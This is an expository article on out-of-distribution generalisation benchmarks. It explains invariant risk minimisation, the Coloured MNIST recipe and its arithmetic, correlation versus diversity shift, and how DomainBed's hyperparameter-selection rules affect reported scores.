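# Synthetic benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation: Coloured MNIST, Rotated MNIST and the linear unit tests

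## Learning from several environments, and why the shifts are made artificially

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained model to keep working on data that differ systematically from its training data. In the usual illustration, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier that has learned "green means cow, beige means camel" makes few training errors but fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presented this as a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already shown similar failures when a commercial image tagger was given real photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tagger's top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For one cow by the sea it returned "water", "beach"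 and "seashore" but no animal, and for another its most specific animal label was "mammal".

### Environments and the worst case

The remedy Arjovsky and colleagues proposed depends on knowing where each photograph came from. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. Grass goes with "cow" in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, while the shape of a cow does not. Shuffling the two collections together removes the evidence that the link varies. Such shuffling is routine. The makers of MNIST, for example, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, deliberately mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

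An environment (many papers say "domain") is a source of data with its own distribution over inputs X and labels Y. The risk R_e(f) is the average loss of a predictor f on data from environment e, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the true label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled training data. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, like the animal's shape. It is spurious if it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments, like the grass.

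Arjovsky and colleagues then set a strict standard for success:

R_OOD(f) = max over e in E_all of R_e(f)

E_all stands for every environment that could arise, including those that nobody has sampled, so a predictor scores well only if it performs well in all of them. Arjovsky (2019), in his doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives some reasons for caution about using the maximum. One environment may be noisier than the rest, in which case it will dominate the score and hide differences in the others. He also considers ERM essentially the best choice if the test environments are drawn from the same distribution as the training ones, the goal is low average error, and nothing else is known about the problem. The worst case is the better measure when the test environment may lie far outside the training range.

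A small regression problem from *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows how much the two standards can differ. X1 is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². Y is X1 plus independent noise, also of variance σ², and X2 is Y plus independent noise of variance 1, so X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect. One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on both features gives X1 the coefficient 1/(σ² + 1) and X2 the coefficient σ²/(σ² + 1), so the coefficient on X2 is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second.

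With equal amounts of data from each environment, ERM gives X1 a weight of 1/16 and X2 a weight of 15/16. (These weights and the figures that follow for this problem are calculated from the published equations.) Its mean squared training error is about 0.94, while predicting from X1 alone gives 15, sixteen times as much. But E_all includes an environment that fixes X2 at one million. There the ERM predictor is off by nearly a million, while the X1 predictor's mean squared error is still 15.

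Robust optimisation, which minimises the error in the worst *training* environment, does not solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, it amounts to reweighting the environments, and every reweighting of these two leaves the coefficient on X2 between 10/11 and 20/21.

The regression problem is harder than the cow problem, which is hard because data is limited. Arjovsky points out in his thesis that an animal's shape predicts its label perfectly and the background does not, so ERM with unlimited data would find the shape, provided that the training pictures include some cows off the grass. In the regression problem, the spurious feature is the better predictor in both training environments, so ERM would still rely on it with more data of the same kind.

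### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The training problem is then:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises R_e(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, for every training environment e

The sum runs over the training environments, and w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w". The first line alone is ERM. The second line adds the condition that the same w must be the best available classifier on top of Φ in every environment. A representation that includes the background colour violates this condition, because the best classifier uses "green" differently when 80% of cows stand on grass than when 90% do. For the two common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the condition means that the expected label given the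 features is the same in all training environments, wherever their features overlap.

Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the whole thing very hard to solve with a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a substitute, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e ( R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² )

Φ is now the entire predictor, and the classifier w is a multiplier fixed at 1. Fixing w loses little generality because Φ can absorb any rescaling. The gradient ∇_w measures how quickly the risk in environment e would change if the multiplier moved slightly away from 1. If the gradient is zero and the loss is convex, 1 is the best multiplier for that environment. The bars and the square turn the gradient into a penalty that is never negative. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the training error, and with λ = 0 the method is ERM.

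In the regression problem, the gradient at the ERM solution is about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so smaller outputs would lower the risk in the first and larger outputs would lower it in the second. The gradients sum to zero, which is all ERM requires. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they cannot cancel. Only two linear predictors have a zero gradient in both environments, X1 and the predictor that always outputs zero, and X1 has the lower training error. The penalty therefore works here, given enough weight. However, the X1 predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM solution only when λ exceeds about 41, and a researcher who tuned λ to minimise training error would set it to zero.

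The method is used in cases that its theory doesn't cover. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments, but their proof requires a number of training environments that grows with the size of the representation. They had no such proof for nonlinear models. Their experiments used two or three environments, and they left open which problems can be solved with so few.

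### Correlation shift and diversity shift

A cow in front of the wrong background is only one way for test data to differ. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate two kinds of difference by looking at the features that do *not* determine the label. Let p be the distribution in training, q the distribution at test, and z a value of such a feature. If z occurs in only one of the two, it contributes to diversity shift. If it occurs in both but goes with different labels, it contributes to correlation shift. In symbols:

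D_div = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

S contains the feature values found in only one environment, and T contains those found in both. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. For a feature with a few discrete values, the integrals become sums.

In a simple example of a correlation shift, there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and 90% of the animals appear against their usual background in training but only 10% do at test. Grass and sand are as common as before, so D_div is 0, while D_cor works out to 0.8. A model trained on art paintings and cartoons and then tested on photographs, an example that *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) mentions in passing, faces a diversity shift. If only the style changes, D_div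 is 1 and D_cor is 0. A detail of the training set can determine which kind of shift occurs. The cow on the beach is a correlation shift if the camels in training stood on similar sand, but mostly a diversity shift if nothing in training looked like a seashore.

The two shifts probably call for different remedies. Under correlation shift, comparing the training environments can reveal the spurious feature, because its link to the label already varies among them. Under diversity shift the test inputs are new, and Arjovsky and colleagues concede that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs covered in training. Researchers still use the distinction. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) studied only diversity shift, which they produced in 40 tabular datasets by removing connected regions from the interior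 of the data and testing on those regions.

### What the designer of a shift knows

Natural data show that models fail but give little evidence about why. Beery and colleagues collected 57,868 pictures from twenty motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier got 19% of the animals wrong at camera locations it had trained on and 41% at new ones. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, removing most of the background, the error still rose from 8% to 20%, so the background is probably not the only cause. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new locations, so that was probably not the reason either. Lighting, camera angle, distance and camouflage could all contribute, and the error rates alone don't show how much each one matters. They also don't show what a perfect model would have scored, since some of the pictures are hard for people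 as well.

Researchers who create a shift artificially know in advance which features will generalise. Coloured MNIST, for instance, tints digits red or green so that colour predicts the label better than shape does in training. Shape is the invariant feature by design, so if accuracy collapses when the link between colour and label is reversed, the model was relying on colour. The drawback, according to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite, is that a method breaks the rules if it uses this advance knowledge, for example by adding rotated copies of the digits to the training data of a rotation benchmark.

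The designer can also set the strength of the shift precisely, which a photographer collecting pictures could not do. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) controls how much the training environments of Coloured MNIST differ by changing the gap between their colour-flip probabilities (the probability, in each environment, that a digit's colour disagrees with its label). *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines rotation and colour in one dataset and spaces its environments 45 degrees apart in rotation and 0.1 apart in colour correlation.

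In Coloured MNIST, 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that uses shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) works out worst-case error rates on this task (R_OOD with mistakes as the loss) for test environments whose colouring may differ from training. It finds about 0.95 for ERM, 0.65 for IRM and 0.25 for a classifier that sees only grey images. IRM therefore closed roughly 43% of the gap between ERM and the best invariant score of 0.25 (calculated from these figures), but its worst-case error was still above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

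Such experiments also require little computation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that each set of Coloured MNIST runs, including repeated seeds, took under half an hour on a single graphics processor.

The drawback of artificial shifts is that the designer chooses which failure can occur. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of natural shifts, acknowledges that synthetic shifts allow clean analysis and controlled experiments, but cautions that robustness to them does not necessarily transfer to the shifts models meet in deployment.

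Three families of benchmark make that trade-off. Rotated MNIST dates from *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* by Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015), who rotated the same 1,000 digits to six angles between 0 and 75 degrees and held out one angle at a time for testing. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) introduced Coloured MNIST, reversing the link between colour and label in the test environment. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) introduced the linear unit tests in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. They replaced images with six small problems sampled from known equations, with both invariant and spurious features, and shuffled the spurious ones at test time.

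## Coloured MNIST and what each number in it does

Arjovsky and colleagues had no theorem covering neural networks, so they tested IRM on one with Coloured MNIST, a dataset they made for the purpose. The procedure for generating the dataset uses four probabilities, and simple arithmetic on them explains most of the scores that models get on it.

### The recipe

Every image goes through the same four steps:

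1. The digit determines a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. The final label is a copy of the preliminary label, flipped with probability 0.25.
3. The colour code is a copy of the *final* label, flipped with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. A colour code of 1 makes the digit red, and a code of 0 makes it green.

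*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) describes a version with 25,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment. The model trains on the coloured images and the final labels, never on the preliminary labels.

In Coloured MNIST, shape causes the label, like X1 in the regression problem, and colour is an effect of the label, like X2. Whether shape causes the label in ordinary digit recognition is open to dispute. In a dialogue written by Arjovsky and colleagues, one student reports the view that the digit a writer has in mind causes the pixels, and another replies that people produce labels by looking at the pixels. This dispute doesn't affect Coloured MNIST, because a program computes the label from the digit.

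The benchmark depends on the order of steps 2 and 3. Because colour follows the final label, it carries information about which labels the noise has flipped, which a network cannot get from shape however well it classifies the digits. If colour were copied from the preliminary label instead, with the same flip probabilities, it would match the final label only 67.5% of the time in the pooled training data, less often than shape does. It would also add no information about the final label once the shape was known. (The 67.5% figure, like the others below that no source reports, is calculated from the recipe, assuming that the two labels are equally common.)

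The shape of a red 3 suggests label 0, but its colour suggests label 1. The probability that its label is 1 is 57% in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 4% in the test environment. If the colour were based on the preliminary label, the probability would be 25% in all three.

### What shape and colour are worth

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of some simple rules, assuming that the model reads every digit correctly.

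| Rule | Training, flip 0.2 | Training, flip 0.1 | Training, pooled | Test, flip 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Follow colour | 80 | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Predict against colour | 20 | 10 | 15 | 90 |
| Best rule for that data | 80 | 90 | 85 | 90 |

The best rule for the pooled data is no more accurate than colour alone, even though it can also use shape, because shape is never strong enough evidence to outweigh colour. If a feature matches the label with probability q, its weight as evidence is its log-odds, ln(q/(1−q)). Shape and colour make their errors independently once the label is fixed, so their weights add when they agree and subtract when they disagree. In the pooled data, colour has a weight of ln(0.85/0.15), about 1.73, and shape ln 3, about 1.10.

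For a red 7, the total log-odds are 2.83 in favour of label 1, which gives it a probability of 94%. For a red 3, they are 1.73 − 1.10, or about 0.64, which still favours label 1 but with a probability of only 65%. Shape therefore changes the confidence of the best pooled classifier but never its prediction. If ERM works as intended, it learns a classifier that follows colour on every image.

Training on one environment alone doesn't help, because colour outweighs shape in both (its log-odds weight is ln 4, about 1.39, in one and ln 9, about 2.20, in the other). Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) tested this on a rebuilt version of the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Their ERM model's test accuracy was 10.5% after training on both environments, 10.9% on the first alone and 10.1% on the second alone. Robust optimisation did little better, at 15.2%.

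### Changing one number at a time

**Label noise.** Without the 25% noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, while colour would still be wrong for 15% of the training digits. The best classifier on the pooled training data would therefore use shape and score 100% in every environment. Shape is the better predictor at any noise level below 15%, but at 25% it is ten percentage points less accurate than colour.

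This doesn't guarantee that a real network would learn shape from noise-free data. As Arjovsky explains, a large network can fit a finite set of training labels in many ways, and training tends to produce a simple one, such as a rule based on the texture of grass. But noise-free Coloured MNIST would resemble the cow problem, so collecting more data should eventually remove any reliance on colour. The main effect of the noise is that more data would not remove that reliance in the actual dataset.

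Noise also makes colour more attractive to a network that memorises its training data, as Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show for linear classifiers with more weights than training examples. Such a classifier can fit every training label, either by using the invariant feature and memorising the exceptions or by using the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions to that. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smaller weights. According to their theorem, this is the spurious one, with high probability, if

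‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

The left side measures how much larger the weights on the invariant feature have to be than those on the spurious one, because the invariant rule is more complex. On the right, n is the number of training examples, γ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the true label, η is the label noise and C is the average increase in weight size needed to memorise one example. The right side is the total increase needed to memorise the additional exceptions that come with the spurious feature. It shrinks to zero as η approaches 0.5, where even a small difference in complexity favours the spurious feature.

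Qiao and Low add the label noise after fixing the spurious feature. Coloured MNIST is harsher because its colours follow the noisy labels. With 50,000 training images, a network that uses shape has about 12,500 exceptions to memorise, while one that uses colour has only 7,500. Colour therefore has the advantage even before accounting for the greater complexity of shape.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* directly varies the label noise in networks trained until they fit every training label. At low noise, the networks that were more accurate on data like the training data were also more accurate after the shift. At high noise the relation reversed, so choosing the network with the higher accuracy before the shift meant choosing the one that did worse after it. The test set had clean labels, and its link between colour and label was weaker than in training rather than reversed.

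IRM can reject colour only because the flip probabilities differ between the two training environments. If both were 0.15, their average would be the same, so the pooled data would be unchanged and ERM would still learn to rely on colour. But the relation between colour and label would be identical in the two environments. Colour would then satisfy IRM's definition of an invariant feature, and no method could reject it by comparing environments.

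The colour-flip probabilities in the two training environments differ by only 0.1, so the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is small at the ideal ERM solution, about +0.058 in the first environment and −0.058 in the second. Predicting from shape alone removes the penalty but raises the average cross-entropy loss from 0.35 to 0.56, so the shape predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 62. Moving the flip probabilities to 0.175 and 0.125 would halve the gap between them, cut the penalty to a quarter and raise the λ threshold to about 250.

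**The reversal at test.** ERM would look like the best method if the colour-flip probability at test were 0.1 or 0.2. When Bae and colleagues tested these two values on fresh images, ERM scored 88.6% and 79.7%, while a model that saw only grey images scored 72.6% and 72.7%.

ERM would also fail at a flip probability of 0.5, but the result would be less informative. Colour would be random, so a model that followed it would score 50%, the same as a model that had learned nothing. At 0.9, a model that has learned nothing still scores about 50%, and only a model that has learned the colour rule and applies it can score near 10%. On the measures from *OoD-Bench*, the change from pooled training data to test data is a correlation shift of 0.75. The diversity shift is 0 because red and green remain equally common throughout.

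The recipe does not fix the **number of images**, but the results depend on it. When Bae and colleagues cut each training environment from 25,000 to 12,500 images, the test accuracy of IRMv1 fell from 66.9% to 58.5%. The IRMv1 penalty was close to zero in both cases, so it could not be used to detect that the model had become less invariant.

### What the 75% ceiling applies to

Most tables of Coloured MNIST results list 75% as the optimum, which is the highest accuracy possible for a predictor that ignores colour. In the test environment, nine digits in ten have the colour that contradicts their label, so a predictor that answers 0 for red and 1 for green is right 90% of the time. A test score above 75% would therefore mean that the model was using colour in the direction that suits this test set, which is not an especially good sign.

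The case for 75% rests on the worst-case standard, R_OOD. Take any fixed predictor, and let M be its accuracy on digits whose colour matches their label and N its accuracy on the others. At flip probability p its overall accuracy is

(1 − p)M + pN

This is a straight line in p, so the average of a predictor's scores at 0.1 and 0.9 equals its score at 0.5. Colour is random at 0.5, and no predictor can score above 75% there, so its scores in the second training environment (0.1) and the test environment (0.9) add up to at most 150%. A predictor that scores 90% at test can score at most 60% in that training environment, and the rule "predict against colour" scores only 10% there. The lower of the two scores can reach 75% only if both are 75%, which following shape achieves.

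Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove a more general result. They show that an invariant predictor is optimal in the worst case if every possible environment can be modified into another possible environment where the rest of the input adds nothing to the invariant feature for predicting the label. They call this the controllability condition. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass, which a photographer could retake in a studio with the same light and wind but a blank background. For Coloured MNIST, the equivalent of the studio is colouring the digits at random.

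Whether a predictor should ignore colour depends on which environments are possible, and that can't be determined from two training environments. If the colour-flip probability always stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, predicting from colour would be right at least 80% of the time, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and reported the mean accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation:

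| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey images (oracle model) | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best invariant predictor (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |

ERM's training accuracy is 2.4 points above 85%, the highest accuracy that a predictor based on shape and colour can reach in the pooled data. The final label depends on nothing else in the image, and with 50,000 images, chance would move the 85% figure by only a fraction of a point, so the excess must come from fitting the noise in individual training labels. Bae and colleagues' scores on fresh images support this, since 88.6% and 79.7% average to about 84%, just under the 85% limit.

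ERM's test accuracy of 17.1% is also higher than the 10% that a pure colour rule would get. A model that followed colour, except on one in ten of the digits where colour and shape disagree, would score 88.5%, 79.5% and 16.5% at flip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Bae and colleagues measured 88.6%, 79.7% and 16.4%. So ERM seems to have learned to use shape a little, possibly as a by-product of memorising. Shape agrees with the label in three quarters of the training images that break the colour rule, so fitting these exceptions often pushes a network towards shape. Consistent with this, the ERM model of Ahuja and colleagues fitted less noise, with a training accuracy of 84.9%, and scored only 10.5% at test. But these are only two experiments with different training settings, so the explanation is still a guess.

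The difficulty of reading the digits probably doesn't explain why ERM fails. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) reports a version with only 0s and 1s, which are easy to tell apart, and a single training environment with a colour-flip probability of 0.1 and the same 25% noise. ERM scored 90% on held-out training data and 10% at test, exactly what a classifier using only colour would score. One form of NURD, the method proposed in the paper, reached 75%, but the researchers had specified which feature to discard by supplying the most intense pixel of each image.

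IRM did far better than ERM at test without being told to ignore colour, but it still relied partly on colour. When Bae and colleagues tested IRMv1 at flip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, its accuracy was 71.4%, 70.8% and 66.9%. This works out to about 72% on digits whose colour matches their label and 66% on the rest. A predictor that ignored colour would do equally well on both.

Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output, separately for each environment. An invariant predictor would produce the same curve in every environment. IRM's curves were much closer together than ERM's but diverged at extreme outputs, which the researchers attributed to the small number of images there.

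The grey-image model is the fairest comparison for IRM. It is trained with ordinary ERM on images without colour. Arjovsky explains in his thesis that a preprocessing step removes the colour, so the network cannot use it. The model is an oracle because its designer must already know that colour is the problem. Its score also shows how much accuracy such a network loses for reasons unrelated to colour, such as misreading digits and fitting noisy labels. In repeat experiments, grey-image models scored 71.4% (Ahuja and colleagues) and 73.0% (Bae and colleagues) in the test environment, so the practical ceiling is a few points below 75%.

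Arjovsky and colleagues write that the oracle model beats IRM "only slightly", which seems generous to IRM because the label noise shrinks the gap between their scores. A predictor that ignores colour and sorts a share r of the digits into the correct half scores 0.25 + 0.5r on the noisy labels, so each point of accuracy corresponds to two points of digit recognition. On this conversion, the oracle model sorted 96% of the test digits correctly, while IRM's score is what a colour-blind model would get by sorting 84% correctly. IRM was also much less stable for Ahuja and colleagues, who measured a test accuracy of 62.8% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points between runs.

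### Methods that match features instead

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that methods other than IRM could also solve this task. Domain adaptation methods try to make the distribution of a model's features the same in every environment. The simplest of them would not reject colour, because half the digits in each environment are red, so the distribution of colours already matches. *Conditional* domain adaptation matches P(h | y), the distribution of the features h given the label y, whereas IRM matches P(y | h), the distribution of the label given the features.

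For Coloured MNIST the two conditions lead to the same choice. Among images with label 1, 80% are red in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so a conditional method would discard colour. In both environments, 75% of these images show a digit from 5 to 9, so the method would keep shape. This works only because the designers kept the mix of digits, and therefore the mix of labels, the same in every environment.

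Suppose that 80% of the digits in the second environment were 5 or above, instead of half. Among images with label 1, the share showing these digits would rise from 75% to 92%, so a conditional method would discard shape too. The relation IRM relies on would not change, because a digit from 5 to 9 would still have label 1 in 75% of cases. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for inputs with finitely many values and randomly flipped labels. For almost every pair of input distributions, matching the features given the label rules out every informative representation, even though using the input unchanged would give an invariant predictor.

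## Choosing hyperparameters when the test environment is hidden

On Coloured MNIST, the IRMv1 objective favours shape over colour only if λ is above about 62, so the method's score depends on λ. Researchers usually choose a hyperparameter like this by training several models with different values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data resembling the test data. They can't do that if the test environment is supposed to be unknown. According to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, some earlier papers relied on heuristics that nobody had studied closely, and others didn't explain their choice. Some methods may therefore have been tuned on the test data.

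### Three selection rules

The DomainBed test suite gives every method the same data, networks and tuning budget. Its first version covers nine training methods and seven image datasets, including Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST. On each dataset, it holds out one environment at a time for testing and trains on the others. Each method gets 20 random hyperparameter settings per test environment, and the whole study is repeated three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. DomainBed uses four fifths of each environment's data for training or final evaluation and the remaining fifth for choosing hyperparameters.

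DomainBed compares three rules for making that choice:

1. Training-domain validation pools the reserved fifths of the training environments and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test data have a similar distribution to the training data.
2. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains on all but one of the training environments, scores the model on the omitted one and repeats this for each of them. It picks the hyperparameters with the best average score and retrains on all the training environments. It assumes that training and test environments come from one common distribution over environments, and that the goal is good average performance across it.
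3. Test-domain selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on the reserved fifth of the test environment. It assumes that the researcher has labelled test data.

If researchers could use the third rule without limit, they could train on the test environment, which would make the results meaningless. DomainBed therefore allows each method 20 queries, one per hyperparameter setting, and evaluates each model only at the end of training, so that nobody can use test data to decide when to stop. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* still does not accept test-domain selection as a valid way to benchmark methods. The scores can be too high because selection uses test data, or too low because it tries only 20 settings.

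### Coloured MNIST, one test environment at a time

DomainBed treats the three colour-flip probabilities of Coloured MNIST as three environments and tests on each in turn. The original experiment corresponds only to the test on the 0.9 environment. The table gives the accuracy of ERM and IRM in per cent.

| Selection rule | Method | Test on 0.1 | Test on 0.2 | Test on 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
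| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain selection | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Test-domain selection | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

ERM does well on the 0.2 environment because the other two cancel each other out. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images from the 0.1 environment and in 10% of those from the 0.9 environment, which makes 50% in the pooled data. Its log-odds weight is therefore zero, and the best pooled classifier uses shape alone. (These figures, and others below that no source reports, are calculated from the recipe.)

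Testing on 0.1 gives nearly the same result. Colour matches the label in 45% of the pooled training images, so its weight is −0.20, far too small to outweigh shape at 1.10. ERM again learns to follow shape without help. The two training environments link colour to the label in the same direction only when 0.9 is the test environment, and that is also the only case in which colour outweighs shape.

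On this reasoning, ERM should score 75%, 75% and 10%, with an average of 53.3%. Its actual average of 52.0% looks like random guessing, although the model didn't guess randomly in any of the three tests. Averaging also makes real differences between methods look smaller. Under test-domain selection, IRM beats ERM by 35 points on the 0.9 environment but by only 11.7 points on average. When two methods' averages differ by a few tenths of a point, the difference may come entirely from the two environments with no misleading correlation to overcome.

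Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation has the lowest averages, and the recipe may explain why. When 0.1 is the test environment, the rule can use only the 0.2 and 0.9 environments. A model trained on 0.2 alone learns to follow colour and scores about 10% on 0.9, while one trained on 0.9 alone learns to predict against colour and scores about 20% on 0.2. These scores average 15%, whereas an untrained model would get 50%, so the rule favours models that have learned as little as possible. This would explain why, across the nine methods, 15 of the 18 scores on the 0.1 and 0.2 environments lie between 40% and 55%.

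### Why validation prefers colour

When 0.9 is the test environment, the validation images come from the 0.1 and 0.2 environments. Colour predicts 85% of their labels correctly and shape 75%, so choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy will favour a colour-based model if one is available. More validation data would not help, because the ten-point gap is already far larger than the sampling error. If the three environments share MNIST's 70,000 digits equally, the validation set has about 9,300 images, and the gap is about 17 standard errors.

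Selecting for the worst training environment instead of the average would not help either, because colour is right 80% of the time in the worst one. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation has the same problem here. A colour-based model trained on the 0.1 environment scores 80% on the 0.2 environment, and one trained on 0.2 scores 90% on 0.1.

As a model moves from following colour to following shape, its validation accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, while its test accuracy rises from 10% to 75%. The ERM model that scored 30% under test-domain selection behaved like one that follows shape on three in ten of the digits where colour and shape disagree. Such a model would have a validation accuracy of about 82%, so training-domain validation would select a pure colour model instead, with its 85%.

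IRM's results show the effect most clearly. From the same 20 training runs, test-domain selection picked a model that scored 65.2% on the 0.9 environment, while training-domain validation picked one that scored 10.1%.

The original IRM experiment must have avoided this problem somehow. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) report that the experiment's λ stays low until epoch 190 and then jumps to a large value, and that these settings came from a grid search. That search is very unlikely to have selected them by accuracy on the training environments, because the jump lowers that accuracy.

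### Is a method without a selection rule incomplete?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* argues that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it needs its own assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. IRM's 65.2% shows that a suitable setting exists, but not how a user could find it without test labels. The paper accepts that methods that don't specify how to choose hyperparameters can be useful steps in a research programme. It recommends that researchers say when they used the test domain to choose hyperparameters, and that they not compare those results with baselines tuned without test data.

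Ramé and colleagues defend test-domain selection. They point out that under training-domain validation, learning the causal feature brings no benefit if the spurious feature predicts better in training, and they blame this for the poor results of every method on Coloured MNIST. They add that models with equally good validation accuracy can behave very differently at test, and that training-domain validation tends to favour weak penalties. They also consider test-domain selection more realistic, because anyone deploying a model would label at least a few examples to check that it works. They nevertheless call both positions reasonable and report results under both rules.

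The practical argument has some force here, because even ten labelled images from the 0.9 environment would expose a colour-based model. It would get about one right, while a shape-based model would get seven or eight. But a model that predicted *against* colour would get about nine right, so a high score is weaker evidence of invariance once a researcher can use test labels.

This may have affected published scores. SAND-mask belongs to a family of methods that update the network's weights only where the training environments agree on the direction. On the 0.1 environment, it scored 72.0% under training-domain validation and 79.9% under test-domain selection. The second score is above the 75% limit for a model that ignores colour. Test-domain selection therefore seems to have picked at least one run that used colour in the direction that suited the test, though the score's standard error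 of 3.8 points leaves some doubt.

Coloured MNIST clearly violates the assumption behind training-domain validation. The assumption behind leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is harder to reject, since 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 could all be draws from some wide distribution. But environments at 0.1 and 0.2 provide no evidence that a third might be at 0.9.

Recent theoretical work has a similar problem, because it relies on assumptions about the test environment that Coloured MNIST does not always satisfy. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si et al., 2025) derives a bound on test error by assuming that the test environment is a mixture of the training environments, and says this generally holds. On Coloured MNIST it holds only when the 0.2 environment is the test environment, which is exactly seven parts of the 0.1 environment and one part of the 0.9 environment. No mixture of 0.1 and 0.2 has a colour-flip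 probability above 0.2, so none can match the 0.9 environment. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong et al., 2024) assumes that test environments are sampled independently of the training ones, which it expects to be trivially true in practice. Coloured MNIST does not fit this assumption, because its designers chose the 0.9 environment to reverse the training correlation.

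Some selection rule might still work without test data. IRM instead assumes that some relation to the label stays fixed, and the two training environments contain evidence about which relation that is. To use this evidence, Ramé and colleagues mention selecting models by their calibration (whether their confidence matches how often they are right) instead of their accuracy. A model that follows colour with 85% confidence is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so it is miscalibrated in both, whereas a model that follows shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both. A rule that picked the most accurate model among those calibrated in every training environment would therefore select the one that follows shape.

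The accuracy requirement matters because a model that always gives 50% confidence is also calibrated. It is less certain whether such a rule would work with real networks, because the IRMv1 penalty, which measures something similar, did not reveal the loss of invariance in Bae and colleagues' smaller training set.

### Later methods under both rules

Fishr, proposed by Ramé and colleagues, compares how much the loss gradients vary from example to example within each environment. If v_e is the vector of these variances in environment e, with one entry per network weight, and v is the average of v_e over the environments, the penalty is the average of ‖v_e − v‖². A colour-based model makes twice as many errors in the 0.2 environment as in the 0.1 environment. Errors tend to produce large gradients, so the variances differ and the penalty is high. Matching the variances also brought the losses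 in the two training environments closer together. Their squared difference was 0.01 for ERM and about 0.000004 for Fishr.

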